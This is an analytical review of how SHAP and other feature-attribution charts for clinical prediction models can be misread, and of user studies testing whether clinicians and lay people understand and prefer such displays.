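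Respiratory rate is an even clearer example. The intensive care patient breathes 26 times a minute, which adds 0.60 to the predicted log-odds. A sedative could slow the breathing until this contribution disappeared, and the predicted risk would fall from 40% to 27%. The patient would be no better and could be in more danger, because fast breathing is a sign of the illness.

Some features reflect the care a patient received rather than the illness itself. A drug is on the medication list because a doctor saw a reason to prescribe it, and it may be missing because no doctor did. Attieh, Al Hazzouri and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, discuss a model of heart complications in 4,960 patients on immunotherapy. One of the model's reported features was not being treated with ACE inhibitors or diuretics, two kinds of heart and blood pressure drug.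 They consider this more plausible as a marker of the patient's heart condition, or of the reasons for treatment, than as a cause of complications. The feature would therefore be a poor basis for starting or stopping either drug.

The way clinicians write notes can have a similar effect. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, more severe anxiety and self-harm predicted less severe suicidal thoughts. The researchers attributed this to clinicians, who may emphasise some symptoms and play down others when recording several at once. A chart from this model could show self-harm in blue, and it would be dangerous to read blue as "protective".

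The word "protective" appears in published readings of SHAP plots. Paul and Syed Masood (2026), in *An explainable machine learning framework for cardiovascular risk prediction*, trained models on about 70,000 records and included a waterfall plot for one patient. They write that weight is a risk factor and that "age and BP are protective factors for the predicted probability". Elsewhere, they report that older age and higher systolic pressure always push predictions towards high risk.

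In context, the sentence is partly defensible, because it concerns one patient and the phrase "for the predicted probability" limits it to the model's output. It probably means that this patient is younger than average and has lower blood pressure, so both features lowered the prediction. But "protective factor" means something that reduces disease, which age does not do. "This patient's age lowered the prediction relative to the average" would have been accurate. Paul and Syed Masood then suggest that such plots can give patients lay explanations that support lifestyle changes. That use requires a causal reading, yet they acknowledge in their limitations section that the feature analysis lacks a causal grounding.

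Joyce's BMI could be misread in the same way. It lowers her predicted risk by about 2 points, but that is not a reason to advise her to stay overweight. The prediction may be lower because cancers of the gullet and stomach often cause weight loss, so a patient who has kept her weight looks less likely to have one.

A feature can get a blue bar even if it has no effect on the disease. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a diabetes example in which a measurement, G, depends both on diabetes and on another variable, C. C has no influence on diabetes, yet high values of C get negative Shapley values. Suppose that G is blood glucose and C is a recent sugary meal. A high glucose reading is less suspicious if the patient has just eaten, so a good model is right to lower the predicted risk when the meal is recorded, even though the meal does not protect the patient from diabetes.

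*Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of live births after fertility treatment, found embryo quality and the woman's age important to its model, but it warns readers not to conclude that changing such a variable would change the chance of a birth.

### Information the model never had

A chart accounts fully only for the model's inputs, but it can look like a complete account of the patient because its bars add up exactly to the prediction. QCancer uses 15 inputs to predict gastro-oesophageal cancer. Joyce's doctor knows that her swallowing has got worse over time, that she normally enjoys food and that no relatives have a relevant history. QCancer receives only "difficulty swallowing: yes" and "loss of appetite: yes", and nothing about her family. The chart has no bar for this missing information, and the bars would still add up exactly if the doctor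 knew something that made cancer far more likely.

A feature may also stand in for something that nobody recorded. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* notes that a high SHAP value may belong to such a proxy rather than to a direct cause. If frail patients tend to arrive by ambulance and the record has no measure of frailty, the plot may show a long bar for "arrived by ambulance". A doctor who then adjusts the model's estimate for frailty could be counting it twice.

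### How related measurements share credit

Clinical records often contain several measurements of nearly the same thing. Wang and colleagues warn that SHAP can divide the credit between such features arbitrarily. Their examples are creatinine and eGFR (a measure of kidney function estimated from creatinine), and systolic and mean arterial pressure.

Suppose one model adds 1.0 log-odds for a patient's high creatinine and ignores eGFR, while a second adds 0.5 for high creatinine and 0.5 for low eGFR. If the two measurements always move together, the models make the same prediction for every patient. But creatinine could have the longest bar in the first chart, while both kidney measurements rank below a feature that contributes 0.7 in the second. A clinician who compared only the longest bars would think the models treated this patient's kidney function differently.

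Retraining alone can cause this kind of change. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining a model with a different random seed changed the most important feature in 68% of 77 public datasets. The paper also proves that when features are collinear, no ranking from a single model can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete at once. In random forests, which average many decision trees, the imbalance between related features shrinks as trees are added, but in boosted trees it gets worse as the correlation rises.

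The bars also depend on how SHAP fills in missing features. The usual version, which specialists call interventional, takes values from reference patients without checking that the combination is realistic. It may pair the creatinine of someone in kidney failure with the eGFR of a healthy person, and the bars then depend partly on the model's output for a patient who couldn't exist. Another version fills in only realistic values, but it gives eGFR a bar of 0.5 even for the model that ignores eGFR, because knowing the eGFR reveals the creatinine. Neither version is obviously better.

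Creatinine and eGFR together get 1.0 in all of these calculations, so adding up the bars for related measurements is safer than comparing them one by one. Developers can add them up in advance, as Lundberg and colleagues did for the hypoxaemia display.

### When explanation methods disagree

Different methods can rank features differently for the same patient and prediction. Suppose a patient has findings A, B and C. A or B alone adds 20 points of risk, but having both adds no more, and C always adds 8. SHAP gives A and B 10 points each and ranks C last, while Occlusion-1 gives A and B zero and ranks C first.

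LIME differs from both because it relies on predictions for records similar to the patient's. Suppose predicted risk rises with lactate up to 4 mmol/L and then levels off. For a patient with a lactate of 9, LIME may give lactate almost no weight because nearby values lead to the same predicted risk. SHAP compares the patient with a reference group that mostly has normal lactate, so the lactate bar is long. Attieh and colleagues note that LIME's explanations can also be sensitive to how the software generates the similar records.

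*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports how Australian critical-care staff responded when two explanation methods disagreed. In 2024, Rahman's team interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses and showed them a prototype that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead and gives three main factors for each alert. Participants saw two real cases, each with factors from both methods. In one case, the first method's top factor matched the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, while none of the second method's factors did. In the other, both methods included the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

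The disagreement did not much trouble the participants, as long as the alerts were accurate. Three said different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision, and six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because it was up to staff to find out what was wrong. But three participants thought ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and one senior doctor said information out of context might make him less certain.

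That attitude makes sense if the alert is only meant to send someone to the bedside. It is riskier if the factors guide what the clinician does there. Seven participants wanted explanations that fitted their own reasoning, and a senior neonatal doctor preferred the second method because it "fits with my ground truth". But an explanation can match a doctor's view of the patient and still misdescribe the model. The study's own standard has a similar weakness, because the model may not have relied on the vital sign that set off the alarm, even though that sign was part of the patient's decline.

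The evidence is also narrow. Rahman's team recruited the 14 participants through clinical collaborators and their contacts. The team chose only cases in which the prediction was correct, so the interviews can't show whether conflicting explanations would have alerted anyone to a false alarm.

### The theoretical case against Shapley values

Bilodeau and colleagues make the most general criticism. It applies to any method, including SHAP, whose contributions add up to the output and which treats each feature separately when the model is additive. They prove that if the model can be moderately complex, a user who has only the contributions can't be sure of beating random guessing on a what-if question, such as whether raising a feature would raise the prediction.

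This is because a contribution depends on patients far from the one on the screen. Suppose a model uses only potassium and predicts a 20% risk at a level of 5 and a slightly higher risk at 5.1. If its average prediction for the reference group is 10%, the bar for a patient with a level of 5 is +10 points. A second model could make the same predictions near this patient but higher ones for the reference group, averaging 30%, and the bar would be −10 points. The proof extends this idea to show that almost any local behaviour can occur with any bar.

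Contributions can mislead even outside the worst case covered by such a proof, and in models that were not built to deceive. For one family of simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the sign of the contribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ordinary neural networks on standard datasets, varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and found that SHAP values were close to guessing at predicting the direction in which the model's output changed. On simple tabular data, LIME and methods based on the model's local slope could do better.

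These results don't apply to linear models, and the experiments used neural networks, whereas many clinical models are boosted trees. Still, the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to use a bar to answer a what-if question.

*The Attribution Impossibility* says that its result is not a criticism of SHAP, which correctly computes the Shapley values of each model, and attributes the problem to relying on a single model. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it helps clinicians less, because they didn't ask for a fair division of the prediction among the features.

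Another response is to build causal knowledge into the calculation. Asymmetric Shapley values, for example, allow only orderings in which causes come before their effects. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates the causal relations among features from the data and uses them to weight the contributions. According to *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026), however, such methods still explain a model's output or a related estimate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* accepts a causal reading only if the model approximates the true average outcome well and the user has specified the causal graph correctly. Few hospitals could justify such a graph for a ward model with 40 inputs.

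Günther and colleagues propose a more modest remedy, an "explanation card" that accompanies the SHAP values. The software varies one feature for a patient and the 50 most similar records, then plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as two lines. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the SHAP plot to judge roughly how the prediction would change. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning against using the plot this way.

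Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly instead of inferring its behaviour from the bars. A clinician who wants to know what the model would predict with a lactate of 2 can enter 2 and read the new prediction. This shows exactly how the model's output changes, but not how a treatment that changed the lactate would affect the patient. The user also has to change related measurements together, because lowering the creatinine without changing the eGFR describes a patient who could not exist.

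## How well do people read these plots when tested?

Healthcare researchers seldom test whether people read an explanation correctly. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from a working AI model. Of the 33 studies that assessed understanding, 17 relied only on participants' own reports of how well they understood, and just two tested understanding with a questionnaire.

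Neither of the two studies provides much evidence about clinicians, because both were among the seven in the review whose participants were not mainly people with medical training. One involved a chatbot that explains the causes of cancer to patients' relatives, and the other involved a model of coronary heart disease.

The review covers papers up to May 2024, but newer studies still rely on ratings, which don't show whether anyone read a chart correctly. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internal medicine physicians looked at three patient cases with several kinds of explanation and gave SHAP's cohort plots the highest score, 4.5 out of 5. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven items, with averages between 3.60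 and 4.60. An older study, *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, found that 19 of 23 professionals considered a coloured risk bar easy to interpret, and their ratings of a contribution plot were not significantly different.

Such ratings can be misleading. In an eye-tracking study of physicians, Nagendran and Festor found that self-reports were a poor guide to how clinicians interact with AI. In their review, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues describe a cervical cancer study in which most of the experts called the charts easy to interpret and could pick out the major and minor features, but still didn't understand how the model worked. The reviewers therefore treat understanding the explanation and understanding the model as separate outcomes, and warn against substituting one for the other.

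### Ranking, direction and addition

Collaris and colleagues compared the bar chart, the waterfall plot and the force plot in two online experiments. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All had at least a bachelor's degree, but they were not clinicians.

The plots showed how 12 features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms, contributed to a model's price for a house in 1970s Boston. Each participant saw two of the three plots, for different houses, and answered nine questions about each. Two questions were about ranking, such as which feature mattered most. Four were about direction, such as whether a feature raised or lowered the price. The other three were about addition, such as the combined effect of two features.

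The first experiment had 267 participants after attention checks. The researchers published a regression rather than a simple list of scores, but its coefficients can be converted into approximate rates of correct answers for a typical participant:

| Questions | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Addition | 49% | 56% | 40% |

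Most people could find the biggest contribution, but they got about half of the other questions wrong.

The waterfall plot's lead of seven points over the bar chart on addition was not statistically significant, even though its staircase is designed to show how contributions add up. Collaris and colleagues chose the number of participants to detect medium-sized differences, so they could easily have missed a small benefit. Still, this experiment doesn't support a hospital's decision to use the waterfall plot on the grounds that it teaches readers how the prediction adds up.

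Participants scored about six percentage points lower overall with the force plot than with the bar chart, or roughly half a question out of nine. They also took longer on the ranking questions with the force plot and rated it less informative. The gap in scores was mainly among people who saw the force plot first. Those who had already used another plot did about as well with the force plot as with the others, perhaps because they had learned what to look for.

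The second experiment tested the redesigned waterfall and force plots with 279 new participants. Neither redesign brought a notable improvement. The force plot no longer seemed much worse than the bar chart, although the evidence for this change was weak. Collaris and colleagues still conclude that the force plot was "consistently worse" and recommend avoiding it, which goes further than their second experiment supports. They acknowledge that its horizontal layout may be part of the problem, because people are more used to bars stacked in rows.

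Some wrong answers may be due to the questions more than the charts. One addition question asked for the minimal set of features that would put the price above a given amount. If the researchers had ignored the word "minimal" when scoring, 52% of participants would have been correct. Excluding this question and another very hard one did not substantially change the comparison between plots.

In these experiments, people who rated a plot as more informative also tended to score higher, so the ratings had some value. However, across both experiments, participants who reported knowing more about AI rated the plots as more informative but scored slightly lower. This is weak evidence, because the effect was small and the knowledge was self-reported, but it gives no reason to assume that a clinician who feels comfortable with AI can skip the instructions.

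### From house prices to patients

Collaris and colleagues say that their recommendations apply to all users regardless of visual literacy, cognitive skill or experience with AI. This claim is too broad because they compared more and less skilled people within a sample of online participants, which provides little evidence about how a nurse or doctor reads a chart about a patient. They leave healthcare to future work.

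The ranking results probably generalize best to clinicians, because finding the longest bar takes no knowledge of houses or medicine. Clinicians have no obvious advantage or disadvantage at this task compared with other graduates.

Adding up bars is likely to be harder on a clinical chart. The house charts showed amounts in money, so a participant who added two bars correctly had a meaningful answer. A clinician who does the same on a log-odds chart still has to convert the result into a risk. The researchers expect people to interpret the plots in largely the same way when a model predicts a probability, but that seems optimistic for a chart in log-odds.

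The direction of a feature's contribution can also be more confusing in medicine, because some clinical models predict good outcomes. One of the lung cancer models in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* predicts survival for at least 24 months. A doctor used to deterioration scores could correctly identify the positive bars on its charts but mistake them for signs that the patient is at higher risk.

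Test conditions also differ from clinical ones. The house-price participants spent about 25 minutes on the task, with nothing else to attend to. A clinician on a ward round has a few seconds, but knows the patient and may have seen the same kind of chart many times. We can't tell from the experiments which of these differences matters more.

### What would happen if the feature changed?

The most worrying result came from one of the direction questions, in which Collaris and colleagues asked what would happen to the predicted price if a given feature increased. Participants could choose rise, fall, stay the same or can't tell. The last was correct, because SHAP values divide up the current prediction and don't show what the model would predict for a different house. Yet 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall.

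The researchers suspect that participants relied on common sense, such as the assumption that more crime lowers a house's value. If so, their answers came mostly from what they already knew about houses rather than from the chart.

Clinicians know far more about illness than most people know about Boston house prices, so they may be even more inclined to answer this way. A doctor who sees a red bar for lactate will assume that a higher lactate would raise the predicted risk. In most models this will be true, so the doctor will never discover that the chart did not show it. The assumption fails when the model departs from medical expectations in ways a clinician might hope an explanation would reveal, for example by predicting a lower risk above some lactate level because those patients received more aggressive treatment.

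The quiz comes close to encouraging a similar mistake. Another question asked which features would increase the predicted price if the model did not consider them. The expected answer is presumably the features with negative bars. But the model was made of boosted trees, in which features can interact, so the bars aren't enough to tell how removing a feature would change the prediction. A participant who knew this might have hesitated. The scores therefore measure how well people work with the bars, which is not quite the same as knowing what the model would do.

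This misreading isn't limited to lay people. In a 2022 study of data scientists, Collaris and other colleagues found that people may expect a small change in an important feature to change the prediction, even when the explanation method doesn't guarantee this. A 2024 Brazilian study by Moreira Cunha and Diniz Junqueira Barbosa, cited in a later paper by Collaris and colleagues, found that SHAP's default charts can confuse even people with a background in mathematics or statistics and intermediate to advanced knowledge of machine learning. Since even people who build models can make these mistakes, a short caption under the chart is unlikely to be enough for other readers.

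Lay readers also have what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand something much better than they do. An earlier study by Chromik and colleagues looked for this illusion in people reading explanations whose contributions add up to the prediction. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, reports that those readers drew conclusions about the whole model from explanations of single predictions.

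Xuan and colleagues then tested for over-reading directly, with 200 online participants. They used four kinds of explanation, including feature importance, and asked participants to judge two statements about each. One statement was about information the explanation gave, and the other was about information it did not give, so the correct response to the second was to recognise that it couldn't be judged from the explanation. Participants also reported their confidence.

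Feature importance was one of the two easiest explanations to understand and also one of the two most misleading. Confidence was a useful sign of correct reading only for information that the explanation gave. On statements about that information, people who were right were more confident than those who were wrong, but people who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

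That study used logistic regression and decision trees, which people can inspect directly, so the mistakes cannot be attributed to an explanation that approximated the model poorly. It did not use SHAP, so its result concerns importance displays as a kind of explanation.

A quiz about one chart at a time can also miss errors that clinicians make when they generalize from one patient to another. Günther and colleagues describe a hypothetical doctor who assumes that similar patients of a similar age will have similar SHAP values for age. They plot one patient with the 50 most similar records to show that these values can vary a great deal. The example shows only that the mistake is possible. To find out how common it is, researchers would have to show clinicians two or more charts and ask what they expect for the next patient.

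### What does the percentage mean?

Rago and colleagues tested whether people understood what the percentage beside a feature stands for, a more basic question than any of the what-if questions. The explanations concerned QCancer's risk estimates for fictitious patients. The participants were 94 members of the public, recruited through Prolific, and 69 medical students at British universities. The students had an average age of 22, and only two had ever used a medical AI tool.

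Each participant saw four patients, two with a SHAP chart and two with an explanation from Occlusion-1, which resets one feature at a time to a healthy baseline. Half of the participants saw the Occlusion-1 explanations as charts, and the other half saw them as text, with one sentence per feature on how much it raised or lowered the risk.

Participants first had to name the most important feature, mainly as an attention check. Among the public, 72% got at least three of the four right, as did 86% of the students. As in the house-price experiments, people could usually find the largest contribution.

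On a new page, participants then chose one of four descriptions of the percentage they had just seen. Someone guessing at random would be right 25% of the time. Rago and colleagues report the results as odds, which correspond to these percentages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 32% (19–43%) | 24% (11–47%) |
| Occlusion-1, chart and text combined | 24% (9–38%) | 39% (28–52%) |

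Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than guessing. In neither group was there a significant difference between the two methods.

Participants did poorly even though a note above each explanation gave the meaning of the percentages in words close to those of the correct description. Either they didn't read the note or they didn't take it in.

For SHAP, though, the test may be a little unfair. The correct description used wording that few people would choose: it called the percentage "a representative importance" of the patient's value compared with the baseline, taking into account various combinations of the other features. One of the wrong descriptions, "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature", is much plainer and close to the truth. It is wrong because SHAP divides up the difference between the patient's risk and the baseline patient's risk,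 and because the percentage can be negative. A reader who chose it would understand the chart better than one who thought the percentage was the average risk of patients with that feature, but both would score zero.

This objection doesn't apply to Occlusion-1, whose correct description was simple: the change in predicted risk when the feature is set to its baseline value. The public still did no better than chance. Rago and colleagues concede that the task may have been too difficult, but say the descriptions were simple enough for the low scores to raise doubts about how well people understand such explanations in general.

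The same participants also rated their own understanding of each explanation, and their trust in it, from 0 to 10. The average scores were:

| Explanation | Public, understanding | Public, trust | Students, understanding | Students, trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 4.82 | 6.18 | 6.73 (probably a misprint) |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 5.06 | 6.81 | 6.03 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 5.41 | 6.73 | 5.66 |

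The students' trust score for SHAP charts can't be right as printed. The printed score is the highest of the three, but the paper's text describes it as the lowest. It also matches the students' understanding score for Occlusion-1 text, including the standard deviation, so someone probably copied the wrong number.

Both the students and the public rated their understanding of the SHAP chart somewhat above the middle of the scale, but about three quarters of the students and two thirds of the public couldn't identify what its percentages meant. A hospital that collected only ratings would have concluded that people understood the chart reasonably well.

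When Rago and colleagues combined the chart and text versions of Occlusion-1, both groups rated their understanding of it and trust in it about half a point higher than for SHAP. But the text accounted for much of this preference. Both groups rated their understanding of the text significantly higher than their understanding of the SHAP chart, while the Occlusion-1 chart had no significant advantage. The researchers did not test SHAP as text because they could not find a wording that was both faithful and easy to follow. Their experiment therefore can't show whether people preferred Occlusion-1 itself or explanations written as text.

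The public trusted the text more than the SHAP chart, and the students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more. These differences were small and were among several comparisons, so neither is a strong basis for choosing a design. The extra trust also can't be attributed to better understanding of the numbers, since the tests found no clear difference in comprehension between the methods.

### Tests with practising clinicians

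Very few studies have tested how well people read these plots. The main one is a 2026 study of intubation in intensive care, which tested 206 clinicians on three displays of SHAP values. Its model uses ten physiological variables recorded over the previous six hours to estimate the chance that a patient will need a breathing tube within the next hour.

Ordinary SHAP plots are a poor fit for such a model because doctors want to see whether a measurement is getting better or worse. Ten variables with six hourly readings each can also produce 60 contributions to show. The researchers therefore designed a force plot and a bar chart that include time. They also designed a heatmap, a grid that combines the patient's measurements with their SHAP values. This is different from the heatmaps that imaging software lays over a scan.

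The clinicians answered seven multiple-choice comprehension questions. They were right 92% of the time with the force plot, 90% with the bar chart and 76% with the heatmap. The overall average was 78%, well below the simple average of these three figures (86%), so the questions may also have covered other things.

The clinicians gave the heatmap the highest scores for usefulness, ease of use and intention to use it, each averaging close to 3.8, even though it was the display they read least accurately. Their preference may be sensible, since a clinician could accept a slower start with a display that shows more of what matters.

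The force plot's good result is hard to compare with the house-price experiments, which it seems to contradict. The intensive-care force plot was a new design that included time, and it scored only two points higher than the bar chart. Both scores are similar to the 87% that lay graduates achieved on ranking questions with a bar chart. If the clinicians' questions mainly involved reading values off the display, both studies show that people are good at this. High scores on such questions would not show whether clinicians can avoid the what-if mistake.

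The study also recruited its clinicians through Prolific, so they answered an online survey about a patient they weren't treating. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues warn that such services may not be trustworthy, although they understand why researchers use them. Clinicians are hard to recruit, and 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies in their review had 16 participants or fewer. A test with 206 participants is unusual, and more valuable than another set of ratings from five or ten colleagues.

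In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) built two kinds of model to predict ten-year survival after treatment for prostate cancer. One kind had to follow clinicians' expectations about certain features, such as predicted survival never improving as the cancer stage rises, and the other did not. In a randomised experiment, the researchers showed clinicians how the models made their predictions for individual patients. The more the two models differed in how they handled a patient's case, the more apparent the difference was to the clinicians.

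That is mildly encouraging, because clinicians must have understood something about how the models worked. But noticing a large difference between two models is easier than explaining what one bar means, and in practice a clinician usually sees only one model.

Interviews suggest that some clinicians would struggle with SHAP plots. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 study with cardiovascular professionals, participants strongly supported SHAP as a way to understand a prediction, but several initially found the axis labels and units unclear. One said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." A brief explanation cleared this up, and most then described the chart as intuitive, though this is their own rating rather than a test of comprehension.

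Another clinician in the study approved of the chart because the most relevant feature was, as expected, NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. A cardiologist who sees a familiar marker at the top can feel that the chart makes sense without knowing anything about SHAP or what the chart's axis measures.

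## Which displays do clinicians prefer, and what do they want added?

Clinicians who compare several kinds of explanation usually like SHAP best. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews of about half an hour each with 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. The participants saw a prototype that uses seven blood measurements to predict whether a patient's heart failure is about to worsen. One of the cardiologists admitted not knowing what a SHAP value is.

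Everyone saw three explanations of the same prediction for the same patient. The first was a SHAP bar chart. The second was a table of counterfactual explanations, which listed three sets of altered blood values that would have changed the prediction. The third was a rule from a method called Anchors: if two of the blood values meet certain conditions, the predicted risk is between 67% and 100%.

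Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first, mainly because it was quick to read. Ten found the Anchors rule too simple to be very informative.

But seven participants misunderstood something about the SHAP explanation, compared with six for the counterfactuals and four for Anchors. These differences are too small to mean much, but they don't suggest that participants preferred SHAP because they understood it better. Participants didn't clearly trust SHAP more either, since eleven made positive comments about trust in connection with it and twelve did so for the counterfactuals.

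The participants were recruited through professional contacts, and one of the interviewers had helped develop the prototype. They saw only one example of each explanation, after a short introduction, so the rankings are first impressions. An earlier study of 11 clinicians, which the paper summarises, used invented intensive care data and also found a preference for SHAP. Its researchers warned that SHAP can give clinicians a false sense of understanding and reinforce what they already believe.

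### How much does a preference show?

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia judged predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed admission. Five worked in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. Each reviewed the cases of ten real patients, with three explanations per patient: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree from a method called AraucanaXAI, and a Bayesian network, which is a separate model that links the features and the outcome through probabilities.

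The infectious disease specialists chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation in 72% of their answers. The emergency doctors chose SHAP in 44% and AraucanaXAI in 36%. One emergency doctor, who thought aloud during the survey, liked AraucanaXAI's tree because it resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors already have in mind. That may explain the difference, but each percentage comes from 50 answers by five people, so one person's preferences could change it by up to 20 points. When clinicians rated how understandable and helpful each explanation was, the two specialties' ratings differed significantly only for the Bayesian network.

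Individual preference may matter as much as specialty. Bergomi and colleagues gave each set of ten patients to one clinician from each department, and none of the five pairs reached even moderate agreement in their ratings.

This study also gives a rough test of whether the display clinicians prefer helps them make good decisions. SHAP scored highest on the statement that the explanation helps the clinician make a proper decision. Yet half of the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians agreed with 86% of all predictions on average, although they knew that some were wrong. They must therefore have accepted at least 72% of the wrong predictions, even if they accepted every correct one.

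That doesn't prove that SHAP misled them. They gave their verdict only after seeing all three explanations, so there was no earlier opinion to compare it with. A "wrong" prediction was also just one that differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and many of these patients were probably borderline cases. Still, the clinicians' belief that the explanation helped them decide is not evidence that it did.

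Clinicians may like SHAP partly because it is quick to read. The two clinicians who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each AraucanaXAI tree. Speed is an advantage on a ward, but people can easily mistake fast reading for understanding. In the intensive care test, clinicians gave their highest ratings to the heatmap, the display they read least accurately. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites experiments in which users found placebo explanations as satisfying as explanations they could act on.

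Preference studies are more useful for finding out what a display lacks, because clinicians know best what information they need about a patient.

### Normal ranges and trends

In the cardiovascular interviews, a heart failure nurse said the SHAP chart would be complete if it included normal ranges. These would be easy to add, and they could prevent clinicians from mistaking an abnormal measurement for a normal one. This mistake can happen when the model's reference group is very sick, because an abnormal measurement can then have a small or blue bar.

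Other clinicians wanted to see change over time. One cardiologist said that for several blood measurements, the trend matters more than a single value. Another said that a risk of 83% was not very informative, but that a tenfold rise in risk would be a reason to call the patient immediately.

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, built a display around such trends. Their system, AICare, predicts death within a year for patients on dialysis and preterm birth for women carrying more than one baby. It plots the predicted risk at every visit and overlays the most influential measurements, with larger markers for more important values. Clicking a feature in a ranked list adds its history to the plot. The system also has a summary written by a language model and a view that compares the patient with others.

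The importance scores come from the model's attention mechanism, the part that weights its inputs, not from SHAP. They range from 0 to 1 and have no sign, so unlike contributions, they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk.

Sixteen clinicians and trainees assessed five patients with AICare and five with a static summary of the same kind of record. They rated the usefulness of AICare's timeline at 83 out of 100 and its feature list at 81, slightly above its written summary (78) and its comparison with other patients (77). But they rated AICare's usability at only 64. Several found the timeline messy or overwhelming when it showed multiple measurements at once, so adding more of what clinicians ask for can make a display harder to use.

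With AICare, average workload fell from 47 to 42 out of 100 and confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5, both statistically significant changes. Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight participants, whose average rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, a gain that was not significant. The five senior clinicians improved from 56% to 80%, while the three juniors fell from 73% to 60%. With five patients per condition, one answer changes a person's score by 20 points, so these figures are compatible with benefit, harm or no effect, and it is unclear whether the rise in confidence was justified.

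The static summary also had no risk prediction, so this study, like the hypoxaemia study, can't separate the value of the display from the value of the prediction.

### Counterfactuals on demand

Eight of the 15 cardiovascular professionals wanted a combination of explanations. One cardiologist suggested showing the SHAP chart by default and the counterfactuals after a click. This is sensible because counterfactuals show how the prediction would change if the inputs were different, which SHAP values can't show.

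Counterfactuals cause their own mistakes, though. Six participants read the table's three rows as measurements over time, when they were separate hypothetical versions of the same patient. Clearer labels could probably prevent this misreading.

A more serious mistake is to treat the changed values as treatment goals. One cardiologist said the table showed which therapeutic paths to pursue. Another warned that it might lead someone to give a transfusion to raise the haemoglobin, which would be wrong.

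Clinicians can also misread SHAP charts as guidance on treatment. A cardiologist said they would factor the SHAP chart into medication dosing and investigate problems such as anaemia. Investigating a low haemoglobin is good practice, but a feature's contribution to a prediction doesn't show what dose of a drug is right. The paper presents this comment as an example of the chart's usefulness, so clinicians' favourable ratings can sometimes reflect a misreading.

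### Symptom groups and clinical rules

Some models have far too many features for a bar chart. The model in *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme case. It uses transcripts of psychiatric interviews to predict whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis, and SHAP gives every word its own contribution. A chart of isolated words is of little use to a psychiatrist, so the team averaged the contributions within each of the interview's 15 symptom areas, such as suspiciousness or ideas of guilt, and drew one bar per area.

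They also added text. One version shows the sentence that pushed the prediction most strongly towards high risk. Another is a short narrative about an influential symptom, written by a language model and followed by a quotation from the interview. A group of 28 psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants rated how interpretable each format was, from 1 to 5:

| Format | Average rating |
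|---|---|
| Bars for single words | 2.18 |
| Coloured words in the text | 2.50 |
| Bars for symptom areas | 3.71 |
| One narrative | 4.08 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentence | 4.25 |
| Symptom bars with one narrative | 4.32 |

The four formats with sentences or narratives scored significantly higher than the two word displays, but did not differ significantly from one another. Fong and colleagues emphasise the preference for combining a graph with text, but that combination scored only 0.07 points higher than a single sentence. The sentence also has the advantage of coming directly from the text that the classifier used, which the ratings don't measure.

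The narrative is less closely tied to the prediction because the language model received the interview excerpt and the name of the symptom, but no SHAP values. The narrative may therefore include details that did not influence the prediction. An automated check found that 6.76% of the narratives' statements were contradicted.

The ratings may also be somewhat inflated, because the questionnaire called the system "very exciting" and invited respondents to join the paper as clinical advisers. The symptom bars have the same weakness as the combined bar in a waterfall plot, since words with opposite contributions cancel out within a symptom area.

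Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026), in *Bridging the Trust Gap*, instead added rules that clinicians might recognise from their training. Their model predicts risk in pregnancy and uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to a category, so a blood pressure can be partly normal and partly elevated. Twelve rules drawn from obstetric guidelines produce a score from 0 to 100, which becomes one of the model's eight features.

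Fourteen health professionals in Bangladesh, all with less than five years' experience, compared three displays for each of three cases: a risk score alone, SHAP alone, and rules with SHAP. They preferred rules with SHAP in 30 of 42 answers (71%). For the high-risk case, where an explanation arguably matters most, only eight preferred rules with SHAP, while six preferred SHAP alone.

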